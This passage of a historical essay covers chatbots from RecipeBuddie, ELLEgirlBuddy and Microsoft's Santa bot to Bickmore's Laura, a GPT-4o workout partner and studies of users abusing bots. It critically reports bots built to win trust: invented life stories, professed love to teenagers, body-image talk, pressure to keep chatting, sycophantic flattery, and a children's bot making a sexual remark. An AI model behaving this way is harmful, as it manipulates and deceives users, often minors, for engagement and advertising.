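Keebler was pleased enough to pay for RecipeBuddie the following year. According to MarketingSherpa's *Kellogg's Tests Instant Messaging RecipeBuddie to Drive Consumer Brand Interaction Online* (2003), the writers first wrote a biography of a 35-year-old married woman in the Chicago suburbs with two children and two pets. Kellogg's gave the bot its own brand name so that the sponsors would not seem to control its answers. If a user typed "I'm sad", it replied, "How would you like some comfort food?"

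More than half of RecipeBuddie's users in any month were repeat users, while other packaged-food sites struggled to get 10 to 15 percent of their visitors back. Regular users learned to get their recipes in fewer messages, so the team put an advertising link in every third message instead of every fifth, to make sure people in a hurry still saw one.

The marketer in charge also boasted that more than 100,000 people had told the bot "Thank you" or "I love you". She did not give separate counts for the two phrases, and much of this may have been the automatic politeness that Reeves and Nass had found in their experiments. Nobody had asked RecipeBuddie if it was a real person, although the writers had prepared an answer.

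Keebler measured its bot's success by how many people added it, how many messages they exchanged with it, and how many recipes they viewed and printed. Printing a recipe suggests that the user found what they wanted. The published results for the bots aimed at teenagers include no comparable measure.

### ELLEgirlBuddy

The magazine *ELLEgirl* launched ELLEgirlBuddy on 19 February 2002. The bot's persona was a red-haired 16-year-old who lived in San Francisco with her parents and older brother. She liked kickboxing, her kickboxing instructor, the colour periwinkle, *The Catcher in the Rye* and *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and she hoped to design handbags. In one message the bot explained how to shrink a T-shirt and add ribbons, mentioned curling up with a book and a chocolate mocha, and ended with "u?" to get the user to reply in kind.

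The persona also worried about her body. Steeves and Kerr wrote in *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* that such talk presented ELLEgirlBuddy as someone other teenagers might confide in. They said teenagers had done so "by the millions", but that number probably refers to everyone who chatted with the bot, and nobody published how often teenagers confided in it. The bot's writers may have meant the body-image talk to be reassuring, but it invited girls to discuss a painful subject with a program that was run for a fashion magazine and could not detect whether a girl was in trouble.

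Steeves and Kerr give an example of how a company could use such information. A 14-year-old took a personality test on a website. The site told her that she valued her image, and it recommended one of its advertisers, a dieting company. They did not report that ELLEgirlBuddy did anything like this.

Internet News' *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002) reported ELLEgirl's first results. Judy Koutsky, who oversaw the magazine's website, said the bot had increased February traffic by 83 percent over January. The bot was available for only the last ten days of February, so if traffic had stayed at January's level until then, it would have had to nearly quadruple after the launch. That is possible, but other causes may have contributed, and the magazine offered no comparison that would separate them from the bot's effect. New subscriptions also rose steeply in early March.

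Koutsky reported that over 50 percent of users came back, and she credited the persona. Teenagers who chatted with the bot, she said, were "also talking to a friend". Later in 2002, ClickZ's *IM* reported over 50 million messages and almost a million visitors, 58 percent of them repeat visitors. It also reported almost 4 million sessions averaging more than 7 minutes, which add up to more than 450,000 hours. ClickZ described these as visits to the website, though they look more like conversations with the bot. Between 10 and 13 percent of the people who saw a sponsor's advertisement clicked on it, a rate ClickZ considered astounding.

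These numbers are good evidence that the bot held girls' attention and sent them to advertisers. They don't show how many girls considered it a friend, because a girl might have returned for the fashion tips or to laugh at its mistakes. ClickZ itself compared the bot to a "slightly dim" friend who never got the joke.

### "Not enough love in the world"

In the radio interview, Brooke Gladstone asked Bray whether ELLEgirlBuddy crossed a line by telling lonely teenagers that it loved them if they said it first. Bray said he saw nothing wrong with it, and that "there's just not enough love in the world anyway". He called the bot a game with no real harm in it and thought violent video games were probably worse. He also said ActiveBuddy never tried to make anyone think its bots were more than machines.

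Bray's last point, that the bots explained what they were and what they were for when a user first said hello, was largely true and to the company's credit. When Gladstone asked SmarterChild if it was alive, it answered that it was a robot, which Julia's code would have tried to avoid admitting. LindsayBuddy was less clear in a sample conversation, which it opened with "This is LindsayBuddy, built by ActiveBuddy, Inc." A teenager would have to work out from this that nobody was typing, though the greeting was for a returning user and the bot may have said more the first time.

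The company also waited for users to make contact. Klein said it did not want to ruin instant messaging with unwanted marketing, as had happened to email. Guernsey's teenagers had asked for this rule, which protected everyone who never added a bot.

But Gladstone had acknowledged the disclosure when she asked her question. She objected to a machine posing as a friend to sell things to young people. A girl could know that ELLEgirlBuddy was a program and still enjoy being told that it loved her, just as Weizenbaum's secretary had known what ELIZA was when she wanted privacy with it. Bray had begun by saying that the bots were meant to deliver information, not to be an online friend, but his client had already told the press that friendship made its bot so successful.

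Bray was right that nobody had shown that the bot harmed anyone. But ActiveBuddy's figures would not have revealed such harm, because a lonely girl who talked to ELLEgirlBuddy every evening instead of to her classmates would have counted as a loyal user.

### Friendship as a way to collect data

The fullest criticism came from Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa. He published an article on commercial bots in 2004 and wrote another with Marcus Bornfreund, who coined the term "BuddyBots". Kerr and the criminologist Valerie Steeves then applied the argument to children aged 9 to 14.

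A salesperson needs trust, and people give it most readily to friends. According to Steeves and Kerr, ActiveBuddy wanted users to take a bot's recommendation as seriously as a friend's advice to buy a Volvo. The bot therefore told made-up stories about its family, body and hopes, and users responded with real ones about themselves. The company stored the conversations and used them to make the bot better at imitating a friend. Users would then confide more, which would give the company more material. Steeves and Kerr warned that this cycle "could turn vicious", first by helping advertisers target people and later through "more sinister forms of surveillance".

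This warning is much more specific than the one Bray's critics had given on the radio. It explains why a company would want its bot to seem friendly and why the problem should get worse as the technology improves. It also doesn't depend on anyone mistaking the bot for a person.

The companies' own accounts support the part about logs. François Huet, a lead developer who had worked on the technology before Microsoft bought it, said in a 2007 blog interview, Darren's *Windows Live Agents*, that his team kept improving its bots after release by auditing conversations. The RecipeBuddie team read reports every week. When they found people writing in Spanish, they scripted a reply saying the bot was trying to learn the language.

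In these cases, however, human writers looked for common requests and improved the script for everyone, which was slower and less personal than using a bot that learns from each child. A scripted bot could store a name or greet a returning user only if someone had programmed it to. Steeves and Kerr wrote that companies were building "enormous personal profiles" of users, but they relied on descriptions of the business and its privacy policies and did not show an actual profile.

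The last step, that better imitation would lead users to confide more, had the least evidence. RecipeBuddie's regular users had shorter conversations as they got used to it, so familiarity did not always lead people to say more. But they wanted recipes, and teenagers who came to chat may have behaved differently. ActiveBuddy had logs that could have settled the question but did not publish a study of it.

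### Whether users had consented

ActiveBuddy defended its bots as "fully opt-in". Steeves and Kerr replied that a user who adds a bot has agreed only to talk to it, not to let a company keep the conversation and use it for marketing. They thought most users did not know that the company logged what they typed, and would have refused if they had known. They offered no survey of bot users to support this, but they cited a survey of adults in which 57 percent wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information.

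The law did little to protect teenagers. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. It accepted a weaker form of consent if the company kept the data for its own use, including marketing to the child. Steeves and Kerr objected that this treated the surveillance of children at play as almost harmless. A child could also get around the age limit by entering a false birthday, and checking ages reliably would require identifying everyone. Canada's privacy law did not mention children.

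Steeves and Kerr therefore turned to a Canadian code of practice for online shops, which had no legal force, and measured the bots against three of its principles:

- Companies must give customers clear and truthful information, so that they can make an informed choice.
- They must state why they collect personal information before or when they collect it, get consent, and collect and use no more than that purpose requires.
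- They must not exploit children's "credulity, lack of experience or sense of loyalty", and need a parent's verifiable consent to collect a child's data.

ActiveBuddy said it kept conversations "to enhance your experience". Steeves and Kerr called this "disingenuous at best" because they thought the real purpose was to make users feel they were chatting with actual friends. They may have gone too far in saying the logs served to "trick" people, since the bots disclosed that they were bots. But the company's wording was too vague for a 14-year-old or her parents to know what they were agreeing to.

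They expected ActiveBuddy to answer that the user always chose the subject. That reply is weak because the bot's persona brings up its own body-image problems, and its writers had designed its answers to keep the user talking. Kerr had noticed similar pressure from Nicole, a customer-service bot on a software company's website. When he typed that he had no more questions, it replied, "Come on, you have got to have more questions."

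The third principle fits ELLEgirlBuddy best, since its appeal depended on the loyalty people feel to a friend. It is also the hardest to apply, because children's books and television characters win loyalty too, and often sell toys. Unlike them, ELLEgirlBuddy replied to each girl personally and stored what she said.

*ELLEgirl* had retired its bot by the time Steeves and Kerr published. They ended with questions rather than new rules for bots, including whether the law should treat a bot like a person when it negotiates a contract, and whether there are human functions that machines should not perform. Weizenbaum had answered the second question for therapy in 1976, and Steeves and Kerr might have asked it about friendship.

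### Microsoft's Santa Claus

ActiveBuddy changed its name to Colloquis and moved into customer service for companies such as Comcast. Microsoft (2006) announced that it had bought the company on 12 October 2006 and would use its technology for "Windows Live Agents". These bots on Microsoft's messaging service would entertain people and give brands a new place to advertise. Two months later, Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) invited children to send their wish lists to an automated Santa, who could tell them whether they had been naughty or nice.

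Microsoft switched Santa on again in early December 2007. Mintz (2007), in *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*, reported that a reader of the technology site The Register complained that talk of eating pizza had led the bot to bring up oral sex with his underage nieces. One of the site's writers then invited Santa several times to eat pizza. Santa asked what the writer wanted him to eat, said "It's fun to talk about oral sex", and added that he would rather chat about something else.

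Microsoft's spokesman, Adam Sohn, blamed someone for "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". The journalist may have done that, but the nieces had apparently only been talking about pizza. Sohn said that Microsoft had not known the language was in the code and did not suspect a prank. In a statement printed in CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*, the company said it had removed language from the bot's script but was not completely satisfied with the result, and had decided to discontinue Santa. It shut the bot down on 4 December.

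Santa probably ran on ActiveBuddy's technology, though Microsoft did not say so. He was one of the agents on Microsoft's messaging service. *New Topic* (Kartones, 2007), a note by a developer who was building such agents, says Microsoft's official tools used BuddyScript, the language Colloquis had developed. Huet said the tools came with libraries for common small talk and could match a user's sentence to examples with a similar meaning.

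This suggests how the sexual remark could have reached a children's bot. Bray had said that ActiveBuddy's bots usually responded to sexual invitations by asking to talk about something else, and Santa's reply follows that pattern. A writer may have prepared the line to keep conversations clean when adults pestered another bot, and a loose match on the word "eat" could then have triggered it.

Hsu writes that SmarterChild would not give dangerous or otherwise problematic answers because people had written all its answers. Santa's remark was also scripted, but having a human author did not help because the people responsible for the children's bot did not know the line was there. Even after deleting some of the language, they could not be confident about the rest.

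## Laura, the exercise adviser built to be liked, 2002 to 2010

ActiveBuddy counted its users' messages and return visits but never published a test of whether its bots helped them. Timothy Bickmore, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, ran such a test in late 2002 with his supervisor, Rosalind Picard. They put an animated exercise adviser named Laura on people's home computers for a month and measured how much people liked Laura and how much they exercised.

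Like Colby, Bickmore (2003) started from a shortage in his doctoral thesis, *Relational Agents*. Many people could not get the support they needed from others, and he thought computers might fill "this growing void". He asked what a program could do to "actively draw people into relationships" with it, and was mainly interested in relationships that help people change. Studies of psychotherapy had found that patients do better when they get on well with their therapist, whatever the type of therapy. If that also held for software, an exercise adviser that people liked should get them to exercise more.

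### How Laura built a relationship

Bickmore had already worked on REA, an animated estate agent that made small talk before it asked about a buyer's finances. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard report that in a test with 31 people, the small talk made extroverts trust REA more and had no effect on introverts. Each person met REA only once, while Laura had 30 scripted conversations of about ten minutes, one for each day of the month.

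The scripts used techniques that psychologists had observed between people. Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, in *Establishing the computer-patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*, give some of Laura's lines:

- Small talk, such as "So, are you from the East coast?"
- Empathy. If a user reported feeling unwell, Laura looked concerned and said it was sorry to hear that.
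- Humour, such as "If I actually had a mouth I think I'd like Japanese food."
- Memory of earlier talks. The program stored users' answers, so if someone liked to exercise with a friend, Laura could ask about that on a later day.
- Talk about the relationship itself, such as "How is this working out for you? Am I talking too much?"

Laura also used people's first names, nodded and gestured a lot, appeared closer to the screen, and ended each session by asking when they could meet again. The designers phased in these behaviours over the first seven sessions because the bond between a patient and a therapist usually settles at about the seventh.

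Users answered Laura by choosing a phrase from a menu. Bickmore had tried speech recognition and language understanding with REA and found them nowhere near good enough for social conversation. Even when a hidden person did the understanding in the REA test, people felt that REA was not listening, because it had only a fixed set of replies. With a menu, the writers knew everything a user could say at each point and could prepare a suitable reply to each choice. A.L.I.C.E. might respond to news of a death with a cheerful question about the rest of the family. Laura avoided such mistakes because users who felt bad said so by choosing a phrase that already had a suitable reply.

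The menus were less deceptive than ELIZA's method, because the program had the information it reacted to. But to keep the feel of a chat, Laura sometimes invited users to type freely, and the program ignored most of what they typed.

### The trial

The researchers recruited people, mostly students, through fliers and newspaper advertisements in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of the 101 who started, 91 completed the first week. All of them recorded their exercise, wore a pedometer and could read advice about walking. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups. The first used web forms and never saw Laura. The second had a plain Laura, which set goals and discussed obstacles but didn't make small talk, joke or express sympathy. The third had the relational Laura, which gave the same exercise advice but also used all the techniques above.

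The main measure was the working alliance questionnaire. Its bond score reflects how much the client and helper like and trust each other. The researchers reworded some items to suit a machine, so people could agree that Laura understood them "at least in the best way she can".

| Average result | Web forms only | Plain Laura | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond score, day 7 (out of 7) | – | 4.30 | 4.51 |
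| Bond score, day 27 (out of 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (out of 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 (out of 4) | – | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, end of month | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Steps a day, end of month | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, after the trial | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

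The differences in bond, liking, wish to continue and farewells were statistically significant, though the bond scores differed by only a fifth to a third of a point. The other two parts of the questionnaire, which measured whether client and helper agree on goals and tasks, showed no significant difference.

Participants said goodbye by choosing either "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you". Choosing the warmer line took no effort, and some people may have done it out of the automatic politeness that Reeves and Nass had described. But three participants, all from the relational group, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running. Two weeks after the trial ended, people in that group also still wanted to continue with Laura more than the plain group did. They were only slightly keener than the other groups to continue with the exercise programme as a whole, a difference that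 was not statistically significant.

### More liking, no more exercise

All three groups became more active during the month, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. On average, the people with the relational Laura did slightly less than those with the plain one.

After the trial, activity fell in every group, and 63 percent of those who completed the study were back at or below their starting level. Bickmore and Picard wrote that the drop was sharpest in the relational group. That is true when activity is counted in days per week, but the groups differ by only a fraction of a day. Daily minutes of activity fell most among people who had used only web forms. The figures are weak evidence that Laura's friendliness made the relapse worse, but better evidence that it did not prevent one.

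The trial could have missed a small benefit. Many participants were already active, so the researchers looked separately at the 45 or so least active. In that group, people with either version of Laura were active for 30 minutes on 5.7 days a week by the end of the month, compared with 3.4 days for people without Laura. The researchers chose this group after the study had started, which makes the finding less reliable. It suggests that having an adviser helped inactive people, but not that a friendly adviser helped more than a plain one.

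Designers have good reason to care about engagement, because an exercise programme cannot help someone who has stopped using it, but Bickmore and Picard's results show why engagement is a poor substitute for measuring benefit. Laura's relational behaviours increased users' bond with her, their liking for her and their wish to continue, but did not increase how much they exercised. A company that measured only bond, liking and wish to continue would have reported a success. Even a respected clinical questionnaire was a poor measure of benefit. Higher scores are associated with better results when the helper is a human therapist, but Laura's writers could raise part of the score with small talk and first names, without supplying whatever makes a good therapist's patients improve.

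Bickmore and Picard were more hopeful about the relapse. A specialist had told them that a quick gain followed by a quick loss is typical of face-to-face counselling, so they took the relapse as a sign that Laura had reproduced some of counselling's effects. They suggested weaning people off Laura gradually, but added that with a cheap automated system there might be no reason for anyone to stop using it. That view is fairly harmless for a walking programme, but it would also suit a company that makes more money the longer people depend on its product.

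Research on later agents has not settled whether relational behaviour improves health. *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* (2018) cites trials in which relational agents helped people take their medication and manage depression better than programmes without agents. Such trials can show that an agent is useful, but to test whether its friendliness matters, researchers need to compare it with one without relational behaviour, as Bickmore did. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a 2019 review, found that few studies had directly compared programmes with and without relational features.

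### Whether Laura cared

People with the relational Laura agreed significantly more with the bond questionnaire's statement "I feel that Laura cares about me in her own unique way". Bickmore and Picard's *Towards Caring Machines* (2004) also reports what participants said when asked directly if Laura had cared. One answered, "Yes, as much as a computer can care." Another said no, "because I plugged in a number and she had a script". A third detested Laura.

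Hardly anyone in the published interviews was confused about what Laura was. The researchers pointed out that their techniques had worked on a group that included many computer-savvy MIT students, who knew that machines do not really care. They warned that somebody could use the same techniques to convince people they were cared for "and then to exploit them".

### The ethics section

In their longer article, Bickmore and Picard discussed four ethical problems.

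They first considered whether relational agents would replace people's relationships with one another. They thought this might happen, but that agents could also bring people together. An agent could teach social skills to people who find them hard, introduce its user to a support group or, after a run of setbacks at work, contact the user's best friend and arrange an outing. Laura could do none of these things, so the trial did not test whether agents would replace human relationships or encourage them. In a later two-month study, 21 older adults were given the system. According to *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a 2012 review, they exercised more but were not significantly less lonely.

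Bickmore and Picard's second concern was marketing. An agent that earns trust over time would persuade people more effectively than ordinary advertising. They also warned that if people came to rely on agents, as they do on close friends, to help them decide what to believe, value and feel, the agents could become a source of manipulation and "possibly even control over individuals".

The same article cited evidence for part of the mechanism behind this warning. In a 1998 experiment by Youngme Moon, a computer gave people increasingly personal information about itself, and they disclosed more intimate things in return and became more likely to buy a product from it. Moon's result supports Steeves and Kerr's claim, for which they had little evidence, that teenagers would confide more in a better imitation of a friend. Bickmore and Picard also cited a theory of persuasion in which a likeable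 source sways people mostly on decisions that matter little to them, so a friendly agent would be better at selling crackers than houses. Earlier in the article, however, they had suggested using relational agents as salespeople, and their only caution was that relationships can play a role in persuasion "for better or for worse".

The only remedy they offered was to educate users about what relational agents can do, which they called "one important step". Their own trial suggests that this would achieve little, because people can know how a technique works and still respond to it. The MIT students already knew more about computers than any public campaign could teach, and they still formed a stronger bond with the relational Laura. Education might help more if it covered who pays for an agent and what that company wants, since users could then discount some of the agent's advice. But the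 company would keep the same motive, and users would have to resist the agent's influence themselves. A ban on advertising in health advisers would have dealt with the motive directly.

The third problem was sincerity. Bickmore and Picard asked whether it is wrong to use friendly behaviour deliberately to get a result. They compared forming a relationship to a negotiation, in which both sides can win or one side can lose, and left the question for research.

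The last problem was that Laura pretended to care. Her builders thought that for most users "the end seems to justify the means", and quoted a participant who did not know if Laura had feelings but said "it worked for me and I'm happy". But the relational Laura did not get people to exercise more than the plain one did, so the pretence contributed nothing measurable to that end. The builders could still have argued that feeling cared for is pleasant and worth having for itself. That argument is reasonable for an entertainer or a companion, but weaker for a health adviser, whose users want to get fitter.

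### An agent with an invented past

Laura said "I" but claimed no personal history. When Laura told a story about finding time to exercise, it was about someone Laura "knew". Some participants in the 2002 trial of the FitTrack system wanted more, and one wished that Laura would imitate a real person's life. Many researchers felt it would be unethical for an agent to reminisce about its childhood, and in 2009 Bickmore and two colleagues tested whether users agreed.

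They tested a new exercise counsellor with 26 people aged 54 to 67, who talked with it at home for about a month on average and received a dollar for each day they did so. The counsellor told half of them stories about its own life. It told the other half the same stories about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor, changing little except the pronouns. After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they enjoyed the stories, how much they looked forward to talking to the counsellor and how dishonest they felt it was.

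People who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor on any given day, but those who heard about the friend walked significantly more. Ratings of dishonesty were low, averaging 1.7 after the first conversation, and did not differ significantly between the groups.

The result on dishonesty shows that the invented past did not noticeably offend people or drive them away, but it does not show that nobody was deceived. Someone who believed every word would also have rated the counsellor low on dishonesty, and nobody asked participants whether they believed the stories. The experiment also had no honest version for comparison, because the counsellor's friend was invented too. With 13 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

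The group also tested whether variety would keep people interested, because most FitTrack users had found Laura repetitive. In a study of 24 people, a counsellor that varied its wording, order of topics and background picture got more use than one that always gave praise in the same words. But people walked an estimated 850 more steps a day with the repetitive one, though the difference shrank over time. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change* summed up the work on stories and variety as good for engagement and bad for behaviour. Bickmore's group suggested that hearing the same phrases might help form a habit, or that people took a more entertaining counsellor less seriously. They also named addiction as the harmful extreme of engagement, but did not look for signs of it in either experiment.

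### Later tests of the invented past

Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues (2016), in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?*, had 60 people exchange stories with two characters, one who talked about himself and one who talked about an acquaintance. Some people met characters with human pasts, while others met characters who admitted to being artificial. Asked about meeting a celebrity, a "human" character described queuing to have a football signed. The artificial one described talking to the same player, being unable to get an autograph, and keeping the conversation logs.

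People rated the character who talked about himself as more trustworthy (3.95 out of 5, against 3.55) and said they had told him more about themselves. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the worry that such stories seem deceitful. But the results don't ease the worry about actual deceit, because they mean a character can gain trust by talking about a made-up childhood.

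On the main scale, talking about himself increased a character's rapport with people only if he had a human past. The gains in trust and disclosure did not clearly depend on having a human past, but only about 20 people met the two artificial characters, so a real difference might have gone unnoticed. Still, designers may be able to give an agent personal stories that are plainly a computer character's and lose little by it.

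Aylett and colleagues, who were designing a storyteller for people with Alzheimer's disease, accepted in 2023 that the invented pasts Bickmore gave his characters increased engagement, but they decided against using them or offering companionship. They quoted Malcolm Fisk, who had told a robotics conference that companionship with a robot can "only be founded on deception" because a robot can only imitate feelings. They thought this went too far, since a child can talk to a soft toy without being deceived, but they took it seriously for a machine whose whole purpose is an emotional relationship. They also noted that standard questionnaires about trust in computers do not measure whether a user believes in a character or is happily pretending, and they wanted researchers to start asking users about this. Asking it in the 2009 experiment would have made the results much more informative.

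### A language model as an exercise partner

Laura's menus and repetition were limits of the technology, so a program that could converse freely might have led users who liked it to exercise more. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month trial of such a program with 280 student volunteers in Lausanne. For three months, some exercised alone, some had another participant as a partner, and some had Alex, an AI partner that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw a human-looking Alex and another saw a cyborg. The researchers then removed the partners and tracked everyone's steps for three more months.

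Students could chat with their partner and see the partner's progress towards 10,000 steps a day. The researchers told them that Alex was an AI. But Alex reported taking steps, which the model made up each hour to give the student a suitable challenge. Some students enjoyed the competition. Others could not take it seriously, and one said "there isn't a person walking in front of me".

Bond scores with Alex were about 4 to 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for human partners. But the human partners were strangers, and some pairs never exchanged a message, whereas Alex wrote at one o'clock if a day had passed without messages. Students felt more strongly that someone was there when their partner was human.

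Alex's advantage in bond did not carry over to walking. Neither AI group walked significantly more than the students who exercised alone. Students with human partners walked more than those with the cyborg, both during the three months and afterwards. Measured by change from their starting levels, both AI groups did worse than the students who exercised alone. Silacci and colleagues list this result as partial support for their prediction that partners would increase walking, although it is in the opposite direction.

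More than half the participants dropped out before the end, and the researchers warn that the trial may have been too small to detect modest effects, so Alex may have had some benefit that the trial missed. Still, the results repeat the pattern of 2002, with a far more capable program and a much larger difference in bond.

Silacci and colleagues suggest that part of Alex's appeal came from sycophancy, the tendency of language models trained on people's ratings to agree with and flatter their users. They regard Alex's constant warmth as a strength that designers can use, and contrast it with human partners who answered curtly or not at all. But one student with the human-looking Alex reported, "despite all the kind words I didn't get more motivated".

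## Studies of users who abused chatbots, 2005 to 2009

Timothy Bickmore's volunteers knew researchers were studying them, and most of those who used the friendlier version of Laura chose to tell it they would miss it. Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer in interactive systems at the University of Manchester, thought people behave better when they know someone is watching, so she looked at what strangers typed to a chatbot on the web. Some insulted it, threatened it or demanded sex.

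### The workshops in Rome and Montreal

De Angeli, Sheryl Brahnam of Missouri State University and Peter Wallis of the University of Sheffield held a one-day workshop on abuse in Rome on 12 September 2005, at INTERACT 2005, a conference on human-computer interaction. In their call for papers, *Abuse* (2005), they suggested three reasons why people abuse computers. Badly designed software frustrates them. They respond to computers socially, as Reeves and Nass had found, so they may get angry with a computer as they would with a person. They may also feel free to misbehave because they see the machine as an inferior, as a master sees a slave.

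The organisers thought that software designers would soon have to deal with abuse from users. They argued that ordinary software, like a hammer, should not react to abuse, but that a virtual assistant takes part in conversations and so must cope with the games people play in them, some of which are abusive.

They held a second workshop in Montreal in April 2006, with Alan Dix of Lancaster University as a fourth organiser. De Angeli, Brahnam and two colleagues then proposed a special issue of the journal Interaction Studies. Their announcement, *Misuse And Abuse Of Interactive Technologies*, said the workshops had suggested that a badly chosen interface could encourage bad behaviour towards other people as well as towards the machine. It added that a program might harm its user by causing anger, sadness or fear. But in their own log studies, De Angeli and Brahnam examined only what users did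 to chatbots.

### What people typed to Jabberwacky

De Angeli wrote her paper for the Rome workshop with Rollo Carpenter, the British programmer who created the chatbot Jabberwacky, which won the Loebner Prize in 2005. Jabberwacky stored what people typed and reused it as replies to others. Most of its users had said they were human, so it often claimed to be human too, and it accused users of being robots. A filter removed most of the obscenities it would otherwise have learned.

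De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, analysed Jabberwacky's log for 22 November 2004. They took all 103 conversations in which the user had typed more than 20 messages, added 43 shorter ones at random, and excluded ten that were mostly in other languages. Fourteen of the remaining 136 were mainly about hard-core sex. Jabberwacky was designed to have no knowledge of the subject, and when one user proposed sex, it asked whether they wanted to debate it philosophically. Users who wanted to talk about sex still continued for ten turns on average.

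To measure insults, De Angeli and Carpenter listed the 147 most common nouns, verbs and adjectives, counting different forms of a word as one "stem". They classed about 10 percent of the stems as insulting or offensive. The journalist Tony Tysome reported this as 10 percent of the words people used, but the figure counts each stem once, even though users typed "idiot" 10 times and "like" 189 times. The most common swear word appeared 70 times in roughly 6,000 messages, less often than "love", which appeared 86 times. Abuse was common, but it made up less than a tenth of what people typed. The sample also included every long conversation but only some of the short ones, so it may not represent the typical visitor.

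Users called Jabberwacky a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself. Contradictions were inevitable because the program reused answers from many people. One user called it a slave and ordered it to give its name, then became angrier when it refused. Another called it a stupid robot, and swore at it when it replied that it might be stupid but was not a robot.

### Whether people treat computers as people

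De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, reported that users kept returning to the question of who was human and who was a machine, and liked to test what Jabberwacky could understand. De Angeli and Carpenter had explained this with a theory from social psychology that people think of themselves as individuals, group members or human beings, depending on the situation. Talking to a machine makes them think of themselves as human beings, and people tend to belittle those they see as outsiders. If so, users may regard insulting a chatbot as normal rather than rude. De Angeli told Tysome that some users seemed to feel that machines had to be "put in their place", though others treated the bot with compassion, like a new friend.

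This challenged the theory of Reeves and Nass, who had found that students were polite to a tutoring program. De Angeli and Brahnam suspected that the evidence for the theory was incomplete because researchers had too often left out users' unpleasant responses. They concluded that people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a person.

In *Robot Abuse*, a paper for the Rome workshop, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) made a more direct comparison. They repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers believed they were giving a student electric shocks, but used a robot as the student. Every participant went up to the highest voltage, compared with 40 percent in Milgram's study when the student was in the same room and about 65 percent when the student was out of sight. The participants may have doubted that a robot could be hurt, but that would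 still be an important difference in how people treat robots and other people.

The Jabberwacky logs are weaker evidence against Reeves and Nass. People also insult each other anonymously online, and De Angeli and Carpenter did not compare their log with conversations between human strangers. Some of the abuse supports their theory, because calling a program a liar implies that it meant to deceive. The best evidence for De Angeli and Brahnam's conclusion is how much users argued about who was human, since two people chatting rarely need to.

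### Female personas and flirtatious replies

Julia's female persona had already attracted sexual advances from men in the early 1990s. In *Gender affordances of conversational agents* (2012), Brahnam and De Angeli compared nine chatbots. Three had male bodies, three had female bodies, one male and one female bot had no body, and the ninth looked like a robot. Users swore more at the female bots, made more sexual remarks to them, both open and implied, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. Brahnam and De Angeli found that these stereotypes affected the style of the conversations more than their content.

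Brahnam thought that scripting bots to give humanlike replies, whether flirtatious or insulting, often encouraged abuse because it kept up the pretence that the bot was a woman. When users repeatedly asked for sex, Monique, a female bot made by Conversive, gave answers such as "Perhaps" and "Well, I like to think so". These may have been stock replies to questions that the program could not interpret, but to a user they would have looked like flirting. Other designers scripted their bots to answer abuse with insults.

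Phyllis, a bot used by a US defence supply agency, warned an abusive user once and then disappeared, leaving a message that the server had been disconnected. Brahnam objected that this response placed respect for a program above respect for its user. The response also punished curious users, since some people swear at a bot only to find out how it will respond.

Brahnam (2009) argued in *Building character for artificial conversational agents* that designers should make agents credible rather than believable in the artistic sense. When a user propositions a bot, it could answer that it is a computer. It could also give the same dull reply to every obscenity, so that users get bored. These changes are easy to make, and they remove a deception that users don't need. The Jabberwacky log gives some reason to doubt that they would stop the most determined users, who talked about sex for ten turns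 without encouragement. But Jabberwacky gave varied replies and often claimed to be human, so it was not a fair test of Brahnam's proposal.

Dropping the female persona would not entirely stop users from imagining one. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note that people often assign a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even when the design has no explicit gender cues.

### Whether abusing a chatbot is wrong

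Some people think that shouting at a machine vents anger without hurting anyone. Others think that cruelty to a lifelike machine is practice for cruelty to people, much as Kant thought that cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other.

In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), the philosopher Blay Whitby called for a debate on the abuse of humanlike machines. He asked designers to decide whether people may treat these machines in ways that would be wrong if done to humans. He also asked what rules should apply if they may not, and whether designers should try to prevent the abuse. He wanted computing societies to address these questions urgently in their professional codes, because violence towards humanlike machines might desensitise people.

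Dix agreed that the question was important. He argued that if an artificial pet can help a child learn to care for others, a machine that encourages bad behaviour may damage the user's character. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, replied that robots did not yet need their own ethics. He thought it sentimental to speak of abusing a machine that feels nothing, and pointed out that rough treatment, such as robot combat, can help engineers improve their designs.

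In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, De Angeli (2009) asked whether chatbots required new moral rules. Scholars of computer ethics disagreed about whether computers create new moral problems or only change the form of old ones. The philosopher Deborah Johnson took the second view and had proposed three rules for online behaviour: people should follow the norms of the forum they are in, respect others' privacy and property, and not deceive or harass anyone. De Angeli noted that these are close to the rules of ordinary life. Johnson's rules were written to protect people, so they do not settle whether someone may insult a program.

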